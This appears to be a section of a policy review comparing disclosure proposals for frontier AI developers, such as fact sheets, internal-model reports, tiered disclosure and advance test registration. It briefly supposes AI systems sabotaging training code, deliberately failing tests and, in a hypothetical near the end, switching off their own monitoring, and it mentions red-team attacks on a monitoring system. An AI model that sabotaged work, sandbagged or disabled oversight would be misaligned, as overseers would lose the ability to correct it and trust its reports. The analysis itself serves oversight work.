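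Lori Bennear's *What Do We Really Know?* (2008) used more detailed data from Massachusetts and estimated that such effects could explain up to 40 per cent of the decline reported there. If that share applied to a national fall of 45 per cent, the real fall would be 27 per cent. Scott de Marchi and Hamilton's *Assessing the Accuracy of Self-Reported Data* (2006) compared companies' reports with the EPA's air monitors and found that large reported reductions did not always match the measured ones. The inventory probably reduced pollution, but by less than the reported fall.

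The computing threshold in the state AI laws could create a similar illusion, since a model just below it may be as capable as one just above. Over time, better training methods would let more models fall below the threshold, and officials might mistake the shorter list of covered models for a sign of a safer industry.

A factory can release less of a solvent and still sell the same goods, so embarrassment about its emissions pushes it in the direction the public wants. AI differs in an important way because capability is what developers sell. Publishing it may attract customers, and only the risks and weak safeguards are embarrassing. A developer can respond to that embarrassment by improving its safeguards or by testing less thoroughly.

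### Cyberattacks on listed companies

Since 18 December 2023, listed US companies have had four business days to report a material cyberattack under Item 1.05 of Form 8-K. They must describe the nature, scope and timing of the attack and its likely impact on the company, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *Communicating with the SEC When Your Organization Suffers a Cybersecurity Incident*.

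Few companies have used the heading. The law firm Debevoise (2024) counted 11 in roughly the first three months and noted that they were reporting before they had worked out the financial damage. According to Compliance Hub (2026), Debevoise's total had reached 29 by May 2026, only 18 more in the following 26 months. Another 50 companies had used a voluntary heading, Item 8.01, for attacks they had not found to be material, and most never concluded that they were.

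Part of this shift happened because companies followed the regulator's advice. In May 2024 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which wrote the rule, advised them to keep Item 1.05, the mandatory heading, for attacks they had judged material. Greenberg Traurig (2025) found that of 41 companies that reported a new attack between April 2024 and early 2025, 26 used the voluntary heading. The guidance made Item 1.05 more informative, since investors could assume that any attack reported under it was serious.

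Bloomberg Law's *2024's SEC Cybersecurity 8-Ks* (2025) described companies as quick to file but unwilling to give more than the minimum detail. Bloomberg Law had expected far more filings, given how common attacks had become. Nobody outside the companies knows how many attacks they judged immaterial, so the low total could mean that few attacks did serious damage or that companies set a high threshold for materiality. The filings cannot show whether the rule has made any company more secure.

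This case closely resembles the incident rules for frontier AI. In both, the company investigates the event, decides whether it meets a vague standard and writes the report. A rule of this kind has drawn reports from about a dozen companies a year. Such a rule can produce useful warnings but not a reliable count of incidents.

### Why readers often do nothing

Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider, two American law professors, argue in *More Than You Wanted to Know* (2014) that mandatory disclosure usually fails. Legislators like it because it costs the government little and offends few people. But it works only if legislators choose the right facts, companies present them properly, and people read, understand and use them. Most people skip mortgage forms, privacy policies and medical consent forms, and each new form leaves them less attention for the others. Adding detail makes a form more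 complete, but people are then less likely to read it. Once they have required disclosure, legislators may believe they have solved the problem and neglect stronger remedies.

They mainly criticize disclosure to ordinary people who face a complicated and unfamiliar decision. Few members of the public will read a system card hundreds of pages long, so the criticism applies to any law that relies on them to do so. It applies less to disclosure meant for specialists. Turner's team needed only a few people to read the FDA's files closely, and their findings reached doctors who had never read the files.

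In May the SEC (2026) proposed to repeal its climate disclosure rules, arguing that they were costly, exceeded its legal authority and gave investors too little in return. Its chairman, Paul Atkins, wants disclosure to focus on what is material to investors, a standard that would exclude many facts about AI that matter mainly to other people.

Archon Fung, Mary Graham and David Weil are more hopeful in *Full Disclosure* (2007). They find that disclosure changes behaviour when the information fits into decisions people already make. It has to arrive at the right time, in a form that lets people compare their options. The company must then notice that people are choosing differently and have a reason to respond. If any of these conditions is missing, publishing more facts achieves little.

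A favourite example is restaurant hygiene in Los Angeles County, where restaurants have had to display a letter grade in the window since 1998. The conditions favour disclosure, because diners see the grade at the door, understand it at once and can easily eat elsewhere. An early study by Ginger Zhe Jin and Phillip Leslie (2003) found that hospital admissions for food poisoning fell by about 20 per cent after grading began. However, Daniel Ho, Zoe Ashwood and Cassandra Handan-Nader (2019) re-examined the data and found that there had been a large salmonella outbreak in southern California just before then. Admissions fell just as much in neighbouring counties that had not changed their grading, so the earlier study seems to have mistaken recovery from the outbreak for an effect of the grades.

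### Registering tests in advance

Registration works in medicine partly because trials are hard to keep secret. A trial needs patients, doctors and an ethics committee, all of whom know it took place. An AI developer can run a test in an afternoon on its own computers, look at the score, and then register the test as if it had not run it yet. It can also run thousands of small variations, and a complete register of them would be too long to read.

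A register of the few tests that decide whether a model is safe to release would be manageable. SB 53 already holds developers to the tests they promise in their frameworks, but it lets them leave the pass mark vague. An inspector would need the planned pass mark and an automatic log of every run, including those before registration, to match what the FDA has in its files.

### Measures that keep their meaning

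A pound of solvent was the same in 1988 and 1998, yet researchers still struggled to separate real reductions from changes in reporting. AI tests go out of date much faster. Anthropic's best tests of research tasks, for example, had saturated by August 2026. The rules on trial results took about ten years to get from statute to working regulation. If a legislature wrote particular AI tests into law at that pace, the scores it required would be meaningless by the time the rules took effect.

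Developers can run a new test on old models they have kept, an advantage over factories, which cannot go back and measure the air of 1988. If a developer reports the old and new models' scores under the same conditions, readers can follow progress even though the test has changed. The law would need to set the conditions of the comparison and let experts replace the tests.

### Readers who can act

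In response to what is disclosed, the FDA can refuse to approve a drug, a doctor can prescribe a different one, and an investor can sell shares in a polluter. Businesses that buy AI can also change supplier, but the people most at risk from a biological weapon or a cyberattack may not be customers of any AI company. They depend on officials to read the evidence for them. The European Commission can restrict or withdraw a model. Officials in the American states mostly receive summaries and can sue after a violation, so they may have nothing to enforce if a report is frightening but accurate.

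A few specialists could study every report from ten frontier developers, which would be impossible for the roughly 20,000 plants in the toxics inventory. But ten developers are too few for the statistical comparisons that revealed problems in the other industries. Suppose each developer has a 40 per cent chance of filing a complete report in a given year. There is then about a 17 per cent chance that at least six will do so, so a rise from four complete reports to six would be weak evidence that a new law had worked. Officials would have to judge the law by inspecting individual cases.

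### Penalties that regulators use

A sponsor that reports a trial's results one year late could owe $3.65 million, at $10,000 a day. That is more than the maximum fine for a single violation in California, New York or Illinois. Yet about three trials in ten still had no reported results in 2026, because sponsors had little reason to expect a fine. The SEC has been more willing to punish companies. In October 2024 it fined four companies a total of about $7 million for playing down how a well-known hack of the software supplier SolarWinds had affected them. It used its long-standing rules against misleading investors, not the new reporting rule.

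A regulator of frontier AI could easily notice a missing report because there are so few companies to watch, but it might hesitate to punish the company responsible. The FDA can fine one trial sponsor without losing access to the rest, and it receives trial data because companies cannot sell drugs without its approval. The US government's centre for testing AI models gets early access largely because developers agree to give it. If the government fined one of them, it would risk losing a large part of its evidence, unless the law also made access compulsory.

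## Proposals for better disclosure

Reformers disagree mainly about who should receive the missing information. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz favours a short fact sheet for users. Others would send detailed evidence to regulators, competitors or evaluators working inside the company. Several members of Congress have introduced bills, but none had become law when Tam's *United States* reviewed them in late 2026.

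### A fact sheet for users

*AI Model Facts*, an essay by Perault for Andreessen Horowitz, proposes that developers of base models, the models that other companies adapt, publish a brief fact sheet with each release. The sheet would list the date the model's knowledge ends, its release date, the languages it supports, the company's headquarters and links to its terms of service. It could also include scores on well-established tests. Companies that only adapt someone else's model would be exempt, because they cannot know how the original developer trained it.

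Perault argues that people can use a short list of facts, whereas long reports mostly burden the companies that write them. A start-up may lack the lawyers that a large company has to check every statement. A disclosure duty that cost $500,000 a year would take a tenth of the budget of a start-up that spends $5 million, but only a ten-thousandth of the budget of a company that spends $5 billion. Rules meant to restrain the largest developers could therefore protect them from competition.

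Perault also makes a constitutional argument. US courts readily accept laws that require commercial disclosures only if the information is "purely factual and uncontroversial" and the duty is not too burdensome. Perault cites two cases about California laws. In *NetChoice v. Bonta*, a federal appeals court rejected a duty to assess the risk that children would see harmful material online, and held that the limits apply even to reports that only the government reads. In *X Corp. v. Bonta*, the court blocked a law that made social media companies report on their content moderation. Perault expects a duty to predict an AI model's future harms to fail for the same reasons. His objection is weaker against a duty to report test results, because a statement such as "The model completed the attack in six of ten runs" is much closer to a fact than an estimate of the chance of catastrophe.

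Andreessen Horowitz invests in start-ups, so it would gain from lighter duties. Its argument about small companies could still be right, but the state laws already limit their heavier duties to developers with revenue above $500 million. Those developers would also reveal little more by publishing a fact sheet, since California's basic transparency report already includes a model's release date and languages.

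The fact sheet would narrow the publication gap only slightly and the model gap not at all, because developers would publish it only at release. A developer could also choose flattering test conditions. For example, OpenAI could have truthfully listed GPT-6 Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 as either 62.7 or 99.9 per cent, depending on the software around the model.

Some members of Congress want developers to disclose more. The AI Foundation Model Transparency Act, a House bill from March 2026, would have the Federal Trade Commission write disclosure rules. According to FedScoop's *Lawmakers want FTC to take on ‘black box’ AI foundation models*, developers would have to describe their training data, computing and their models' safeguards on subjects such as weapons and health care. Fully open-source models would be exempt, and small companies would get a three-month grace period. The Office of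 Rep. Sara Jacobs (2026) says companies would also disclose whether they collect data from people using the model. A separate Senate bill, the AI Systems Transparency Act, would cover open-source models too, according to WGMD's *Senator Coons Joins Bipartisan Effort to Increase AI Transparency*.

The computing figures would be especially useful because they would let outsiders check whether a released model is above the threshold in the state laws. Supporters also expect companies to compete on what they disclose. Chris MacKenzie of Americans for Responsible Innovation said in Bloomberg Government's *AI Transparency Requirements Emerge as Congress Crafts Framework* that transparency encourages companies to "race to the top" on safety. Disclosure could have that effect on safeguards if customers compare them, but it could also encourage a race in capabilities, which customers already compare.

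### Reports on internal models

In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, Jacob Charnock and three co-authors address the internally deployed models that a fact sheet would miss. They argue that outsiders cannot judge the risk from a developer's research without knowing which models do the work and who checks them. They sort the information that developers should disclose into four categories.

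| Category | Example | Main benefit | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | How internal models compare with public ones on tests of research skill | Outsiders can spot a sudden jump | Reveals strategy and may push rivals to speed up |
| Usage | Which tasks the models do, and for how long without human steering | Shows where an accident could do most damage | Reveals working methods to competitors |
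| Safety mitigations | Monitoring systems, and the results of attempts to defeat them | Outside experts can find weaknesses | Helps attackers or badly behaved models evade the safeguards |
| Governance | Who has access, which uses the company forbids, how it responds to incidents | Shows whether the company controls its own staff and models | May discourage the company from examining itself |

For most of the risks, they propose that a company publish a summary and give the details to regulators or evaluators in confidence. The company could also publish a fact after a delay, or give a relative figure, such as the share of its computing that internal models use, instead of the absolute amount. They acknowledge that a regulator could still disapprove of what it reads in confidence.

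Some evidence suggests that outside scrutiny of safeguards is worthwhile. Charnock and colleagues cite David Rein of METR, who spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its internal agents and found several new vulnerabilities. Someone who knew nothing about the system could not have given Anthropic that help.

The proposed definition of an internal model includes a public model if staff use it for sensitive work, such as writing training code. Otherwise, a company could drop a model from its report by releasing it, even while staff were still using it to build its successor. Companies would report every 90 days, or sooner after a significant change. The 90-day deadline would ensure that they also report gradual improvements.

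For companies that find the whole list too burdensome, the team picks out four items:

- the bad behaviour the company watches for, and its planned response;
- how far internal models differ from public ones in important abilities;
- the safeguards on internal models;
- the share of changes to its training systems that a human expert reviews, and how.

The percentage of changes that humans review is easy to report and informative. Suppose experts review a random 5 per cent of changes and recognise any sabotage they see. They have a 5 per cent chance of catching a single sabotaged change, and a 40 per cent chance of catching at least one out of ten. If a company reports "human review" without the percentage, readers cannot tell whether the safeguard is serious or token.

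These reports would narrow the model gap more than Perault's fact sheet, but the team did not estimate their cost. The team expects most of the work to go into a company's initial inventory of its internal models. It concedes that outsiders could not easily verify the reports, but thinks companies have little incentive to mislead because each report leaves a written record. That is optimistic, since a false record embarrasses a company only if somebody discovers the error. A company could most easily evade reporting by calling a model an experiment and leaving it out of the inventory.

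### Quarterly filings on automated research

In October 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed that firms disclose how they use AI to develop new models (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*). In August, the group's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026) had set out how such a duty could work. The group argues that automated research could speed up every other danger and that human oversight shrinks as automation grows. Nobody outside the companies can yet tell whether automation will lead to runaway progress or stall, because the evidence comes from internal models that they prefer to keep private.

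The August plan is based on the reports that listed companies send to the US markets regulator. Each developer would file confidentially with the federal government every quarter, and also within four business days of discovering a material change in how far it had automated its research. The filings would include figures that an auditor could check, such as the share of computing that AI systems use for autonomous work. Developers' own estimates, such as how many researchers' hours AI had replaced, would only supplement these figures.

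The plan would cover developers that have started training a model with at least 10^26 operations and spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. It would therefore include an investor-funded company that has no revenue and escapes the heavier state duties. The public would get a periodic report on the whole industry and summaries of only one section of the filings, which covers safety, evaluation and oversight.

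An industry-wide report reveals more about each company when there are few of them. Suppose three developers file, and the government reports that on average they use 30 per cent of their computing for autonomous work. A developer whose own figure is 20 per cent can work out that the other two average 35 per cent. In a close race, knowing this might persuade it to automate faster. The government could reduce the danger by publishing a range or waiting a year to publish.

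Developers could also make the figures look better without making anything safer. A company might ask an employee to click "approve" every hour so that a week-long run no longer counts as autonomous. Review rates have a similar weakness. If AI systems make 10,000 changes a day and 20 people review 5 per cent of them, each person has about 19 minutes per change in an eight-hour day. If the number of changes doubles, the company can keep reviewing 5 per cent by giving each change half the time. Americans for Responsible Innovation partly anticipates this by proposing that developers also be required to report whether the volume and speed of the work still let reviewers assess it properly.

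The group promises that no developer would face a penalty for a truthful disclosure alone. But a bad result could still oblige a developer to add safeguards or stop using a model, so officials would need to inspect the tests as well as read the filings.

The idea has some support in the industry. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026) reports that OpenAI's June 2026 blueprint would have the Commerce Department's testing centre measure recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. OpenAI also proposes writing the main state laws into federal law and then overriding the states. The White House may act before Congress. According to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026), a presidential task force headed by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, is considering compulsory reporting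 by AI developers. The task force's recommendations are due within 120 days of 4 October, by 1 February 2027.

### Different details for different readers

In *tiered disclosure*, a developer gives different amounts of detail to different recipients. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) develops an early version. The lead author did the work at Google DeepMind, where two of his co-authors were employed.

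The proposals divide information by how much it would help a competitor. Only the government would learn about a model's architecture, data, computing and training objectives, including those planned for future training runs. Risk assessments, incidents, near misses, dangerous capabilities and safeguards would be disclosed to the government, other developers and selected independent experts. The government could then prepare for a dangerous model before it existed, and developers could learn from each other's accidents without learning how to copy each other's models.

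The division is hard to make. Kolt and colleagues point out that a technique for making a model follow instructions is a safeguard and also makes the model more useful. Sending it to every developer would spread a safety improvement but also give away a commercial advantage. They leave open when each report should be due, and whether a date or a level of capability should trigger it. A date is easier to enforce, but a dangerous ability can appear between reporting dates. The August blueprint's quarterly filings and four-business-day rule are one way to use both.

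Kolt and colleagues suggest encouraging developers to join voluntarily by sharing information only with those that contribute it. A developer could also pay a deposit and get it back in stages as long as it reports in good faith. This incentive would weaken each year as the deposit was returned. If a company paid $50 million and got back $10 million a year, it would risk only the last $10 million by hiding a result in the fifth year. Coordinating on safety can also expose competitors to antitrust risk. *10 Ways AI Labs Can Limit Antitrust Risks Of Safety Pacts* (Seul, Kully and Serafino, 2026) advises companies on this risk.

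Removing a developer's name from a report would protect that developer's reputation, but there are so few frontier developers that readers could often guess the name from the tests, and a single clue might be enough.

Tiered disclosure could narrow all three gaps for the government while changing little for the public. Its main drawback is the risk of leaks. If each official with access has a 1 per cent chance of leaking the file in a year, the chance of at least one leak that year is about 5 per cent with five officials and 26 per cent with thirty. A developer could exploit the fear of leaks by calling everything sensitive, or hide a serious finding in thousands of pages that no official has time to read.

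### Evaluators inside the company

In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let independent evaluators work inside their companies, as Dario Amodei had proposed in his essay "We Must Pace the Frontier". Evaluators who can use a company's systems and ask its staff follow-up questions can check claims that readers of a report cannot, which makes inside access the most direct remedy for the verification gap.

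The value of the promise depends on its terms. In METR's earlier study, Anthropic could refuse requests for information, drop a planned check and redact the public report. A company that wanted to look open could admit evaluators on similar terms and steer them away from its most worrying work. Stronger terms would let evaluators choose their own questions and samples, tell the public when the company refused a request, and stay for a fixed period that the company could not shorten.

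Another difficulty is who pays the evaluators. Anthropic's draft federal bill would require outside evaluators registered with the Commerce Department to review each large developer regularly and to report within 72 hours any imminent risk of a kind the bill names, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). Truthout's *Anthropic Proposes AI Bill With 50-Death Threshold Before Models Can Be Halted* objects that AI companies could end up paying the people who judge them. In The Straits Times' *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers*, Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI calls the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a rival House bill.

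Americans for Responsible Innovation proposes passing developers' fees through a fund run by the regulator, rotating the evaluators, and limiting how much of an evaluator's income can come from one developer. The market is too small for a strict limit. If an evaluator earns the same amount from each of five developers and has no other clients, each provides 20 per cent of its income, so a limit of 10 per cent would put it out of business.

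The group doubts that a healthy market for private evaluators exists yet, so government examiners would do all the work at first. They would include a standing team for each developer, modelled on the Federal Reserve's supervision of the largest banks. Private evaluators could take over some of the checks later, but the government would always judge for itself whether a company's safety framework was good enough. The Great American AI Act, a House draft, would instead have the director of the Commerce Department's testing centre license private verification organisations, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). Government examiners would cost taxpayers more and would have to be as skilled as the people they examine, while private ones might be easier to recruit but would depend on the industry for work.

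### Who should control redaction

A developer knows best which passages would help a competitor, but it also has the most to gain from removing embarrassing ones. An evaluator has no such motive but may not realise that a harmless-looking figure reveals a training method. If the evaluator had the final say on what to remove, companies might stop admitting evaluators voluntarily, or show them less.

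Under a workable compromise, the developer would propose each redaction and would have to explain who could misuse the passage and how. The evaluator could accept the redaction or appeal to a regulator with access to the full text. Most commercial redactions could also expire after a year unless the developer renewed them, because competitors can catch up in less time than that, as DeepSeek did with OpenAI's o1.

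The evaluator should make the final decision on whether the public version gives a fair impression of the private one. An evaluator with that power could have required Anthropic to write "roughly two" instead of "not yet by a factor of 2" in its public August report. The rule would be hard to evade unless the company also kept its doubts out of the private version.

### Registering tests before running them

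Access after the fact does not stop a developer from choosing which results to report. *Advance registration* would address this by having the developer commit to a test before seeing the result, as drug companies do with clinical trials. The developer would file the model version, the questions, the scoring method, the number of attempts, how much effort its staff will put into getting the best performance, and the score at which it will add safeguards. For each registered test, it would later report the result or explain why it had not run the test.

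Suppose a model's true ability is above the danger threshold, but chance gives it a one-in-six probability of scoring below the threshold on any one run. If the developer runs the test four times and reports the lowest score, the probability of a reassuring result is

1 − (5/6)^4 ≈ 52%

If a developer registers a single run and reports the result, the probability stays at about 17 per cent. Registering four runs and reporting their average would be better still.

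Publishing the plan for a test of a model's weapons knowledge in advance could help attackers, and the model might learn the questions from the internet. A developer can avoid both problems with a *cryptographic hash*, a short code that a computer calculates from a document. Changing one word of the document changes the code, and nobody can reconstruct the document from the code. The developer would publish the code before the test and later show the full plan to a regulator, who could recalculate the code and confirm that the plan had not changed.

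A developer could cheat by registering ten plans with different danger thresholds and revealing only the most convenient one. To prevent this, the register would need to number every plan, and the developer would have to show all of them to the regulator. An inspector would also need automatic logs to catch secret runs made before registration. Registration would not help if the model deliberately failed the test or if the test was poor.

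Engineers sometimes have good reasons to change a test plan, for example when a model finds a loophole in the scoring, and they should be free to do so if they report both the original and the revised results. The August blueprint from Americans for Responsible Innovation includes a mild form of registration, in which developers would have to file their danger thresholds with a regulator and explain why their tests are good enough. Registration would narrow the publication gap with little extra work, since developers should write a test plan anyway.

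### One unreleased model, three readers

Suppose a developer lets 800 of its staff use a new model from 1 March 2028 and has no plans to release it. In a simulated corporate network, the model completes an attack in 14 of 20 runs, compared with 5 of 20 for the company's best public model. On a biological weapons test, it scores 47 per cent, below the registered threshold of 50. It writes 60 per cent of the changes to the company's training code, and staff review a tenth of those. In April, during ordinary work, it switches off its own monitoring.

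The table shows how a tiered system could divide this information. It combines ideas from several of the proposals, and none of their authors has endorsed this exact division.

| Subject | Public, every 90 days | Regulator, in confidence | Cleared evaluator, on the premises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existence | Staff are using an unreleased model that is more capable than the public ones | Start date, number of users, training compute | Access lists and computing logs |
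| Hacking | Much better than the company's public models | 14 of 20 runs against 5, with test conditions | Transcripts, and the model itself for new tests |
| Biology | Below the registered threshold, but too close to rule out the danger | 47 per cent against 50, with the margin of error and every run | The questions and answers |
| Research | AI writes most changes to training code, and staff review a tenth of them | Exact shares, and the change since last quarter | A random sample of changes that the evaluator chooses |
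| Monitoring incident | One serious incident, described after the repair | A first account within four business days | Logs, and interviews with the staff involved |
| Training method | Nothing | A general description | The details, if a safety question depends on them |

Under the state laws as they stand, the company would not have to tell the public that the model exists.

Some entries in the table are debatable. Kolt and colleagues would give the government far more information about the training method, so that it could anticipate the next model. Americans for Responsible Innovation would make the review rate public, but probably not the share of changes that AI writes, because it regards most figures on research as commercially sensitive.

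The evaluator's computing logs make the system harder to evade, because serving a frontier model to 800 people takes a lot of chips. If the models the company has declared account for only 70 per cent of the computing its staff use, the evaluator can ask what is using the other 30 per cent. The explanation may be innocent, such as small experiments, but a company could not easily hide a heavily used model by leaving it off the inventory.

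This system would take up the developer's staff time and require it to give up some secrecy. The developer might also decide that the row on biology, where the test cannot rule out the danger, is bad publicity, and run a weaker test next time. The regulator could see from the registered plan that the test had changed.

### Disagreements about facts and values

Evidence could settle some of the disputes between advocates and opponents. Officials could test Perault's claim about start-ups by counting the hours and money that companies of different sizes spend on a disclosure. The burden on small firms matters less for the August blueprint than he suggests, since a company that spends $100 million a year on training can afford a lawyer. Officials could also check how often rivals adopt a method soon after its inventor describes it, although they would have to allow for rivals already working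 on the same idea. It is too early to know whether private evaluators will become numerous and independent enough to trust.

Both sides acknowledge that disclosure can backfire. Kolt and colleagues warn that a duty to report test results may deter rigorous testing, and Charnock and colleagues warn that it may discourage companies from scrutinising their own governance. A legislature could learn something about the size of these effects by comparing the number and difficulty of developers' tests before and after a duty comes into force.

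Other disagreements would remain even if everyone agreed on the facts. Perault judges disclosure mainly by whether it helps users choose a product. By that standard, information about an unreleased model has little value because nobody can buy the model. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *White House to Keep AI Regulatory Framework Secret* argues that Congress, independent experts and the public all have a stake in how companies develop AI. On that view, people are entitled to know about a danger they did not choose, whether or not they are customers.

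Advocates of disclosure also disagree about legal liability. Kolt and colleagues would protect developers from some liability for what they report, as some environmental and financial laws do, while Americans for Responsible Innovation would grant no immunity. More protection should make reports more candid, but it could leave an injured person unable to sue over a danger that the company had reported and failed to fix. People who mainly want to prevent the next accident may accept that risk more readily than people who think victims have a right to compensation.
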